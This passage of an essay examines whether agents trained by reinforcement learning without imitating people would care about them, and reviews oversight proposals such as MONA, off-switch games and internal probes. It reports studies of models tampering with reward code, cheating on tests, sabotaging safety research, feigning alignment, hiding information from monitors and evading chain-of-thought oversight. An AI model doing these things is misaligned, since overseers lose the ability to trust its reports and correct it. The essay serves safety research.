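Knowing what Ahmed thinks and feels doesn't change this. Hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking in order to kill them.

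Most people would do more than note that Ahmed is queuing. They want to fit in, so seeing him queue makes queuing a little more appealing, especially if they admire him. Byrnes attributes this to social drives built into the brain's reward function, and he thinks more than 95 per cent of people have these drives. People still imitate selectively. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, and avoid it if someone she despises does.

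A language model doesn't choose whether to imitate the text it is pretrained on. If the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. A robot can't learn this way from watching a person, because the camera images don't contain the commands the robot would have to send to its own motors.

The second premise therefore holds for learning by watching, but not for every use of human data. Octo, the imitation-trained robot model that Assran and colleagues used for comparison, learned from demonstrations that included the robot's movements as well as images. Adding such demonstrations to a reinforcement learner's training gives the learner some human habits directly.

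Sutton agrees with Byrnes about how animals learn. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that children begin by imitating. Sutton replied that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error but none for imitation. Patel objected that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. He concludes that a machine can become intelligent without imitation. Byrnes agrees, but also thinks imitation is the main reason today's language models are fairly safe.

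One possible objection to the second premise is that an agent might use the same part of its network to represent its own hunger and Ahmed's, so relieving his hunger might also seem good to it. Byrnes rejects the claim that empathy arises by default in this way. Reinforcement learning would tend to separate the two cases, because the agent gets a reward when it eats and none when Ahmed does. After enough meals, its value function would assign zero value to Ahmed eating ice cream.

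### How much of a language model comes from imitation

In a longer essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes illustrates the first premise with the chance that a model correctly proves a difficult theorem, using figures he says are partly made up.

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After RLHF | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30% |

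Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and all later training multiplies it by another 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement. If later training mostly selects among behaviours that the model learned from people, then a model that seems nice probably is nice, for the same reason that a person who seems nice usually is.

But selection can still change the mixture. Let L be friendly behaviour that would last, and B friendly behaviour that would give way to betrayal if a good chance arose. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

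π*(B) / π*(L) = π_ref(B) / π_ref(L) · exp( (r(B) − r(L)) / β )

Suppose that after pretraining, B makes up 10 per cent of all friendly behaviour. Human raters see only the friendliness, so they give B and L the same score. The exponential is then 1, and B still makes up 10 per cent of friendly behaviour after RLHF. The model is friendlier overall, but its friendliness is no more trustworthy than before.

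Now suppose the developer rewards success at difficult tasks, and B scores two points more because it cheats whenever it can. B rises to 45 per cent of friendly behaviour when β is 1, and to 86 per cent when β is 0.5. Byrnes draws the same process as three pie charts, basing the last partly on theory and partly on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. He compares it to an exchange rate, in which developers gain competence but lose some trustworthiness. Better training environments could improve the rate, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate the loss.

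An agent that has never imitated people starts with no lasting friendliness. In his view, this makes the new programmes more dangerous than language models.

Researchers dispute whether B is anywhere near 10 per cent in a real language model. Some have argued that many goals fit good behaviour in training, and that most of these goals would lead a model to scheme. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* holds that such counting arguments provide almost no evidence that pretraining followed by RLHF will eventually produce an intrinsically unsafe model. The number of possible goals is weak evidence unless training picks among them at random. Byrnes also doubts that current models are schemers. His argument about the new agents depends on where their motives would come from, so this criticism of counting mostly doesn't apply to it.

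### Do agents pursue reward?

According to the third premise, an agent cares about people only if its reward makes it care. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, argued against picturing an agent as wanting reward itself, the way a gambler wants money.

In Turner's account, reward shapes what an agent wants, but the agent does not necessarily come to want reward. For example, a trainer might press a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, such as a rule to grab rubbish when it appears in view. The robot may later discover that the button drives its training. But training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, not about the button, so it has no obvious motive to seize the button.

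The CoinRun agent, which had a habit of going right, is a good example. If it had wanted reward and understood that reward came from the coin, it would have collected the coin.

But reward-seeking can also be learned. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering users to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it access, for the first time, to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote the code in its own favour in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. The trained model had therefore generalised from gaming to tampering, but rarely, and after training designed to encourage gaming.

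If Turner is right, the third premise needs a looser reading. The reward wouldn't have to contain a formula for caring. A health agent rewarded for its patients' recovery might come to value their recovery, just as the robot came to value tidy floors. It might equally come to value low readings on a monitor, because acting on either value would earn the same reward in training.

Byrnes and Turner's accounts differ most over rare opportunities to gain by betraying people. Suppose cooperating with people earns an agent more reward in 95 per cent of situations and betraying them earns more in the rest. Byrnes calls it a misconception that an agent trained this way would cooperate in the remaining 5 per cent too. He notes that psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths empathy only made them better at faking it. But an agent that acts out of habit might well cooperate everywhere, since "cooperate"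 is a simpler rule than "cooperate unless betrayal earns more" and works nearly as well.

An agent that explores and plans is more likely to lose such a habit. It can learn the exception once it has tried betrayal in one of the 5 per cent of cases or accurately predicted the result. People had no habit of playing video games, yet they invented them, and the games satisfy drives that evolved for other purposes. Silver and Sutton want agents that discover strategies nobody taught them, and habits from early training are harder to rely on in such agents.

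### When the critic is wrong

A value function or critic can misjudge an unfamiliar plan, but Byrnes points out that an agent that never stops learning will correct many of these errors by acting on them. For a plan that earns its whole reward at once, the update is

V ← V + α( r − V )

V is the estimated value of the plan, r is the reward it earns, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. In the table below, α is 0.5, and a hospital robot carries out any plan whose estimated value is above zero.

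| Plan | Estimate before | Reward for doing it | What the robot does | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mute a patient's alarm so that others can sleep | 8 | −10 | Mutes it once | −1 |
| Rewrite its own reward function | 8 | −10 by the old function, 10 by the new one | Rewrites it once | 9 |
| Let engineers inspect its memory | −5 | 10 | Never allows it | −5 |

Muting the alarm is an ordinary mistake. One bad experience moves the estimate below zero, and the robot stops.

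According to Byrnes, continual learning doesn't help in the other two rows. One covers irreversible actions. Once the robot has rewritten its reward function, the new function produces feedback that reinforces the decision. Creating a second, more powerful agent would be similar, because correcting the first agent's estimate wouldn't remove the second agent. In the last row, the robot avoids the experience that would correct its estimate. People do this deliberately when they refuse an addictive drug, but the same process would also keep a bad estimate from being corrected.

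Byrnes regards errors of generalisation as mostly unimportant outside these two cases. That is reasonable as a claim about what the robot eventually learns, but the patient whose alarm it muted may die before it learns from that first mistake.

Learning can also damage what the agent already knows. Sutton told Patel that deep learning generalises badly, and that training a network on something new often interferes catastrophically with everything it knew before. Learning about alarms might therefore worsen the robot's judgement about medicines. But in the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called such forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind his continual backpropagation algorithm.

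Even perfect updates would only move the estimates towards the reward as written, with all its omissions. A robot that keeps forming new ideas also keeps discovering new kinds of plan, so even if its intentions are good now, they may not stay good.

### Whether gaming would stall progress first

One reader of Byrnes's essay proposed a more hopeful possibility, that developers will have to solve specification gaming before they can build extremely capable agents. AlphaZero became superhuman at games whose rules left almost nothing to exploit, but most valuable work offers more to exploit. If a company asked a million AI agents to do AI research, and they learned to write papers that looked good but contained no real advances, progress would stop until somebody found a lasting solution to gaming, which would also help with alignment.

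Byrnes replied that a company could get useful work without such a cure. Suppose its owner gives an agent an account with $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if she can later withdraw $1 billion from it. She waits a year before pressing the button and uses the time to check for lawbreaking. She doesn't need a way to measure business skill, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would have to learn from very rare rewards, but Byrnes thinks any agent with human-level general ability will be able to do that.

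He compares the button to a supply of an addictive drug that only one person can make. The button would motivate the agent until the agent could seize it. It would also be a poor way to get alignment research done, because the agent would learn to produce convincing arguments, and people have often been convinced by wrong ones.

The reader answered that waiting for human judgement would lose much of the value of automation. He also thought that an agent able to earn $1 billion could probably seize the button, so it would be encouraging if a year passed and it hadn't. Byrnes agreed that this would be encouraging if the agent had a real opportunity. But if the owner had simply guarded the button well, perhaps in an underground bunker, she could learn nothing about the agent's motives from its restraint.

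Byrnes seems right that the strong version of the hopeful view fails. A reward can make an agent more capable even if it is hard to cheat only at the agent's present level of ability. A weaker version may hold, since gaming wastes effort and gives companies a commercial reason to reduce it. Another commenter thought the outcome would depend on when fixes for gaming stop working. If they fail before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in better ones. If they last until AI can also do reliable alignment research, that research may come soon enough. The danger is that they fail in between, when AI can speed up its own development but can't yet be trusted to make it safe.

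### Sutton on the goals of AI

In public, Sutton has mostly answered worries of this kind by discussing who should control AI, and has said little about how to make an agent care about people. He told Patel that an agent's reward function is "arbitrary". It could be winning for a chess player, or getting nuts for a squirrel. For a general agent, he would add a reward for understanding its environment better. None of these rewards would make the agent value people, though a designer could still try to add one that would.

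Patel suggested giving AI robust, prosocial values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents can still teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton then accepted that general principles might make good outcomes more likely, and said that any change should be voluntary. He also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way one wants.

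He regards succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans as inevitable because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He says this leaves room for both good and bad outcomes, and encourages people to think positively about it.

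Sutton wants less centralised control of AI, in which he includes calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power (Hemmadi, *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, 2025). He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit (BetaKit, *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*). At a 2023 panel, he disputed the belief that letting AI set its own goals would be catastrophic (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *What is the future of AI alignment?*). In Shanghai in September 2025, he said that organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it (Shanghai Municipal Government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025). In the abstract for a 2026 lecture at UCLA, *The future of AI*, he again opposes centralised control based on fear.

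Cooperation doesn't require affection, so Sutton could accept every premise of the indifference argument and still expect peace. Traders who care nothing for each other cooperate every day, partly because stealing would leave them worse off than trading. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by trading with people or 30 by taking what they have, but would lose 25 in overcoming their resistance. Taking would leave it with a net gain of 5, so trading is better. If the agent becomes strong enough to lose only 5, taking yields a net gain of 25 and becomes the better option, even though neither side's goals have changed.

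Byrnes illustrates this point with the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could have gained from peaceful trade with Native Americans, but many gained more by killing or enslaving them. He contrasts this with the way working adults treat pets and elderly parents, whom they could rob but would rather have around. Other AIs might punish one that attacked people, which would make an attack less worthwhile. But this would protect people only if those AIs had a reason to defend them and didn't prefer to share what the attacker took.

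In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people already worry about AIs that don't yet exist. Byrnes answers that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is itself a set of predictions about such AIs. He doesn't think Sutton wants human extinction. He thinks Sutton sees only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it forever through a global dictatorship, and so overlooks building it with good motives.

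Sutton's wish for voluntary change depends on that neglected option. He expects the most intelligent beings to gain power, in which case change will remain voluntary only if they want it to. He also told Patel that an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn new things might take in hidden goals along with the knowledge when it merges with them again. He expects this kind of corruption to become a big concern. People would have reason to worry about it too if they depended on the AI's original goals.

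### Reward hacking in language-model agents

Nobody can yet test Byrnes's prediction on the agents it describes. The nearest evidence comes from language models trained with more and more reinforcement learning.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. METR found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on a set of research engineering tasks, and in 0.7 per cent of runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. The gap may exist because the engineering tasks let the model see how the scoring worked. In one of them, o3 had to speed up a calculation, but its program searched for the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it.

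METR then asked o3 ten times whether cheating like this was consistent with what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. This fits the queue example, since the model could state what people wanted without being moved to do it. But o3 had learned from human text, so human data had not been enough to prevent the problem.

Cheating has since made capability hard to measure. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June 2026 estimate ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR doesn't consider these figures robust. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. The time horizon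 is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so the scoring rule can change the estimate greatly.

Even so, 11.3 hours is longer than a working day, so a developer had evidently built a very capable agent without solving specification gaming. This counts against the hope that gaming would stall progress before agents became very capable.

These results concern cheating on tests, and a model can cheat on a test without wishing anyone harm. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether one leads to the other, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their experiment had four main steps:

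1. They took a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through extra training documents or through its instructions. One trick makes a test program exit early with the code that signals success.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming environments from Anthropic's own model training, choosing ones where these tricks worked.
3. The model learned to cheat.
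4. They tested its behaviour in unrelated situations.

Several kinds of misbehaviour rose sharply when the model learned to cheat, although training had never rewarded them. When the researchers asked the model to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding its actual goals. Ordinary RLHF on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

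This looks like strong support for Byrnes, since rewarding competence had weakened a model's good behaviour well beyond the rewarded task, but the researchers' most effective remedies complicate that reading. One was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward was the same, so the difference came from what the model associated with cheating. In human writing, people who cheat on tests are often dishonest in other ways. A model that cheats may take on those other traits too, and telling it that cheating is acceptable breaks the association.

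If this explanation is right, the model's sabotage came partly from its human-imitation prior. An agent that had never read a story about a villain could not generalise from cheating to villainy in this way. The experiment doesn't show whether such an agent would exploit every flaw in its tests but have no tendency to sabotage the research, or would sabotage it because doing so earned more reward.

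### The comparison that would separate the causes

All of these language models were trained to imitate human text before reinforcement learning, so they provide no evidence about the most important case, which is reinforcement learning without that earlier training.

| | Little reinforcement learning | A lot of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Began by imitating people | Mostly friendly chatbots | More cheating, and sabotage in one experiment |
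| Never imitated people | Too incapable to test | AlphaZero and the simulated traffic agents, which never dealt with people |

The traffic agent that Pan and colleagues trained left a car stranded on a slip road because that raised the average speed. It was indifferent to the driver, but it had no concept of one. Byrnes's prediction, by contrast, is about an agent that understands people very well and still doesn't care about them.

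A better experiment would use the same human data in two ways. Researchers could record people living and working together in a virtual world, including the commands they gave their characters. They would then train three agents with the same design:

- The imitator learns to produce the commands that people gave.
- The predictor sees the same recordings but learns only to predict what happens next, as a world model does.
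- The third agent gets no human data and learns about people only by meeting them.

All three would then learn the same job by reinforcement learning until they did it equally well. The reward would depend on how well they did the job and not on people's welfare. Finally, the researchers would give each agent opportunities it never had in training to do the job better by harming someone without being caught. They would repeat this test after increasing amounts of reinforcement learning.

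If Byrnes's argument is right, the predictor would harm people about as readily as the agent with no human data, and perhaps more skilfully. The imitator should do less harm at first, but this advantage should shrink as training continues. If the predictor spared people without being rewarded for it, the second or third premise would be wrong. If the imitator stayed considerate however long it trained, the human-imitation prior would be more durable than Byrnes fears, and developers would have a good reason to keep it.

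The experiment would be hard to run well. The agent without human data might need far more practice to do the job equally well, so the researchers would have to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the extra practice. The agents would also need to understand enough to recognise harm. Otherwise, an agent might spare someone only because it failed to notice the opportunity to harm them. And agents small enough for a university to train might be too weak to plan a betrayal. Ineffable Intelligence, which intends to do without pretraining, would have to build something like the third agent anyway, and could compare it with the other two while all three were still confined to a simulator.

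## Proposed repairs and what they give up

Nobody has run that comparison, so developers don't know how an agent that never imitated people would respond to the safeguards they have to choose. Researchers have proposed repairs for several faults, and most of the repairs would limit the agent's freedom to find plans nobody had thought of.

### Approving one step at a time

Gaming a reward often takes several steps. The fitness agent has to get the tracker off the user's wrist before attaching it to a paint shaker, and removing the tracker earns no reward by itself. The agent learns to remove it because training credits early actions for later reward.

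Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that withholds this credit. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. For each action separately, the agent learns to maximise

r(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

r_I is the reward that action a earns immediately in state s. r_A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later and has to do so without seeing the outcome. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only those whose steps make sense to her.

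Suppose a language model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. The overseer can check that the tests are correct but can't tell how thorough they are. The reward for the program is the share of the tests it passes. The figures below are invented.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit to the tests in ordinary training | Credit to the tests under MONA |
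|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Correct but trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easy. MONA removes this incentive, even though the overseer still can't tell trivial tests from good ones.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and used a frozen copy of it to score the tests. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned higher measured rewards than MONA but produced worse programs, judged by a separate set of good tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

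In their next experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt. Under MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

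The monitor may not have taught the model to hide things. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

In their third environment, a small grid, the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two. Using the published data on neural-network agents, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of games. The MONA agent never blocked it and did what the designers intended in 99.9 per cent of games.

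That agent was trained with perfect approval, which the researchers calculated from the behaviour they wanted. When Heath used trained classifiers to supply the approval, his best agent still never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 per cent of games. He trained it for about 1,500 steps, against roughly a million in the original. Longer training might help, but it might also bring the cheating back, since an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat.

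The approval also has to be independent of results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on outcomes by having a frozen model make the decision and scoring that decision. The gaming returned, as the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality.

MONA directly conflicts with Silver and Sutton's position because it brings back the human prejudgement they want to remove. Farquhar and colleagues accept this tradeoff. They say MONA would make it difficult, if not impossible, to learn a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant.

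An agent trained with MONA can still exceed human performance, because an overseer can recognise good steps that she would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems because they think developers can still detect and fix most gaming.

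In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that while Silver was presenting strategies people don't understand as a benefit, his colleagues at DeepMind were treating them as a danger. Byrnes thinks both are right. He says with regret that he finds MONA too limiting and expects real general intelligence to need long-term goals.

MONA fits LeCun's design more easily. In one variant, the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and uses the overseer's approval as the value of everything after that, much as it would use LeCun's critic. But his critic learns from recorded costs, which are outcomes, so a designer would have to replace it with human judgement.

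Neither design would prevent gaming that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the listed answer. The designer has to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge, unlike a very large step such as "get to the airport".

### An agent that is unsure what people want

The fitness agent would also behave better if it didn't take its formula literally. In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed in 2017, the agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted:

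P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The first factor on the right is large if the written reward would have led to good results, as measured by the true reward, in the situations the designer had in mind. She was thinking of trackers on wrists, where recorded steps and real steps are nearly the same, so the reward she wrote fits "she wants recorded steps" and "she wants walking" about equally well. The table uses the earlier scores and assumes that a user whose tracker is on the shaker doesn't walk at all.

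| Plan | If recorded steps matter | If walking matters | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tracker on a shaking machine | 2.44 | 0.44 | 1.44 | 0.44 |

An agent that gives the two possibilities equal weight and maximises the average still uses the machine. To leave the machine alone, it has to be cautious as well as uncertain, for example by comparing worst cases. The Berkeley researchers used a cautious planner, which in simulations avoided lava, a kind of terrain the designer had not considered when writing the reward. The same caution would make an agent avoid a harmless new method the designer had not considered, which is a serious drawback in a programme meant to produce new discoveries.

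An agent can also reduce its uncertainty by asking. In an assistance game, a person and an agent share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small version of this game to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off.

Suppose a hospital robot is considering moving a patient to a quieter room. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the move is worth +10 to the nurse and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because the patient needs watching. She knows which. The robot has three options:

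- If it moves the patient without asking, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it asks and waits, she switches it off whenever the move is bad, so it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a robot wants what a perfectly rational person wants, letting that person decide whether it acts is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or bad.

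Real nurses make mistakes. If a nurse gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, the robot's choice depends on how confident it is.

| Confidence that the move is good | Acting without asking | Asking a nurse who is never wrong | Asking a nurse who is wrong 10% of the time | With the fallible nurse, the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | Asks |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | Acts without asking |
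| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | Acts without asking |

In this example, the robot asks only if it expects the nurse to be wrong less often than it is. That is sometimes sensible, as when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. It is dangerous when the agent is confident but mistaken. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Ryan Carey that an agent with wrong assumptions about the person's values or rationality can refuse correction even in an assistance game.

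An agent that learns from one user for years will usually grow more confident about what she wants, and it will have less reason to defer to her as it becomes more capable. Designers could keep it artificially unsure of what she wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

Deference can disappear for other reasons too. If asking takes up nursing time worth more than 3, even the robot with 70 per cent confidence does better by acting without asking. The robot might also be able to find out another way, for example by disabling its switch and reading the patient's notes before deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this loophole.

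Even a free question to a perfectly rational person may not be enough when the agent knows things she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI that has some code for deleting a user's files. The code suits either an old or a new operating system. She knows which system she has, the AI knows which code it has, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

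| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a user with the old system refuses, because she would lose 1 on average by running the code. A user with the new system agrees, because she would gain 2 on average. The average payoff over all four combinations is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, so an AI that shares the user's interests will sometimes act without consulting her.

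Here the AI could tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that she can then make every decision without any loss. But they also show that partial fixes, such as letting the AI send limited messages or giving the person somewhat better information, can make the AI defer less often. An agent with superhuman knowledge could probably never tell its user everything relevant.

A designer can avoid depending on uncertainty by making the off switch valuable in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of separate utilities that guarantee the agent stays corrigible in an adapted version of Garber's game. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent checks whether it would still turn off if it waited and was then told to stop. A designer would have to write that check so that it still works after the agent learns new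 ways around a switch.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that an agent in an assistance game is unsure which utility function a person has but assumes she has one. If her preferences are inconsistent, or change because of what the agent does, asking her more questions may only make the agent more confident in a poor description of what she wants.

For a long time, assistance games could be solved only in tiny examples. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits AssistanceZero with the first scalable method. The AssistanceZero agent helped effectively in the game Minecraft, where the person could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ building goals. This is good evidence that an agent can be useful without knowing the goal beforehand, but it is little evidence of whether a more powerful agent would accept being switched off.

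Silver and Sutton's design could accommodate this repair fairly easily. Bi-level reward adjustment treats the user's satisfaction as a score to maximise, but a designer could have the agent treat it as evidence about her wishes instead. The agent would then gain nothing by flattering her, since flattery would make its evidence worse. LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost is harder to combine with this repair, because an agent that is certain of its objective defers only to someone who never makes mistakes (the bottom row of the nurse table).

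### A language model as interpreter

A language model can already recognize that attaching a fitness tracker to a paint shaker doesn't make anyone fitter. Developers could use this ability in the reward without making the agent imitate people. The language model could write the reward as code before training, or it could score a record of what the agent did.

Language models can write reward code that works well. In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues used Eureka, a system based on GPT-4, to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. Agents trained on these rewards outperformed those trained on rewards written by human experts in 83 per cent of the tasks. But Eureka generated many versions and kept the ones that did best on a measure of success that people had already supplied, and a user who asks for help getting fitter hasn't supplied such a measure.

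Developers have used language models as judges for goals without such a measure. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI did this for answers to medical questions. A language model wrote a checklist for each question, with items such as whether the answer mentioned a particular warning sign. A judge model then used the checklist to reward a smaller model in training. The smaller model did better on a health benchmark than one trained on a single overall score. A checklist like this could help the fitness agent, whose designer would otherwise have to think of every warning sign herself.

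But judges can be easy to fool. Also in 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues studied language models that judge an answer by comparing it with a correct reference answer. Many accepted a lone colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" alone. The researchers had noticed the problem when a model they were training stopped solving problems and produced only such openings. They then trained a judge on examples of this trick, which made it much harder to fool in this way, but the fix targets only one known trick.

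In Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment, the judge succeeded at checking that the tests were correct, but the model still gamed the reward because the judge had not been assigned to check the tests' coverage. DeepSeek avoided learned judges when it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero. Its researchers explained in January 2025 that such a judge may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning.

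In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that an agent trained from scratch would put far more optimization pressure on the judge than a chatbot does. RLHF only makes some of a chatbot's existing behaviours more common, whereas an agent that never imitated anyone would have to learn all its behaviour from the reward.

Byrnes considers the reply that strong optimisation against a learned judge leads to harmless nonsense, such as a model that prints "bean" over and over. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed model fits that description. But a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and too much reinforcement learning damages them. Byrnes expects the opposite in an agent that gets its abilities from reinforcement learning, because the optimisation that finds the judge's mistakes also makes the agent more capable. Such an agent could end up intelligently pursuing outcomes that the judge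 wrongly scores highly. Nobody has built one, so his prediction remains untested.

Using a language model in the reward brings human text back into a research programme meant to do without it. Whether the agent still counts as learning without imitation depends on what the programme was meant to avoid. The agent did not learn by imitating people, so it has no human habits to fall back on when the language model misjudges an action. In the proposed comparison of three agents, it would be closer to the one that never saw human data than to the imitator, though human knowledge would still determine which of its actions earn reward.

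Silver and Sutton could accept a language model in the reward without losing much, as long as it judges results. It can score a drop in a user's blood pressure, and her satisfaction with it, without any account of how the agent achieved it. If it judges plans in advance, the agent is again limited to what its judge can recognize as good, which is their objection to human raters. Ineffable Intelligence's promise of "no pre-training" is stricter, and a pretrained language model in the reward would satisfy it only on a narrow reading.

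In LeCun's design, a language model could write guardrail costs or score predicted states. To score those states, it would need them translated into words, and it would miss any detail the translation left out. Freezing the model to keep the cost immutable would also prevent anyone from correcting the model's mistakes.

### Rewarding what the agent is thinking

All these judges score an agent's behaviour, or the part of it they can see. Suppose an agent gains 10 by cheating and loses 50 if somebody notices, which happens 10 per cent of the time. Cheating then gains it 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average. A large enough penalty would remove this incentive, but it would also give the agent more to gain from hiding its cheating. Byrnes argues that a reward of this kind can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things", and that a capable agent will eventually learn to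 avoid getting caught.

He calls such rewards "behaviorist" and thinks safe agents will need non-behaviorist ones, which also depend on what is happening inside the agent. Readings from probes in the agent's planning system help determine the reward, so the agent could lose reward for intending to deceive someone, even if nobody would ever have found out.

Byrnes believes that human kindness works in roughly this way. Many people feel guilty just imagining betraying a friend, even though nobody knows. He estimates that the genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. If he is right, the reward function for a decent agent could be short, and researchers might find it by studying the brain.

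Byrnes describes non-behaviorist rewards as an underdeveloped science and says he doesn't know how the relevant part of the brain works. He also says nobody has a plan for a reward function that gives strong reason to believe the agent wouldn't want to kill its programmers and users if it could. In December 2025 he published an essay called *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. Reinforcement learning researchers have spent decades improving the algorithms that maximise rewards, and have given much less attention to what the rewards should be.

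In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its intention to do so. A second model that read this reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it.

Probes might be harder to evade than written reasoning because they would read the computation that produces the plan. But training would still favour ways of making the same plan that the probes don't recognise. An agent could also learn to avoid the thoughts that reduce its reward while still doing harm, as people do when they eat meat and prefer not to think about the slaughterhouse.

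The repair also limits how freely an agent can develop. To use probes, designers must know which internal patterns represent deception, and those patterns may change as the agent learns, just as the inputs to a frozen guardrail may. Designers could slow the changes or retrain the probes often, but either would limit an agent that is meant to learn continuously and perhaps reason in ways no human does.

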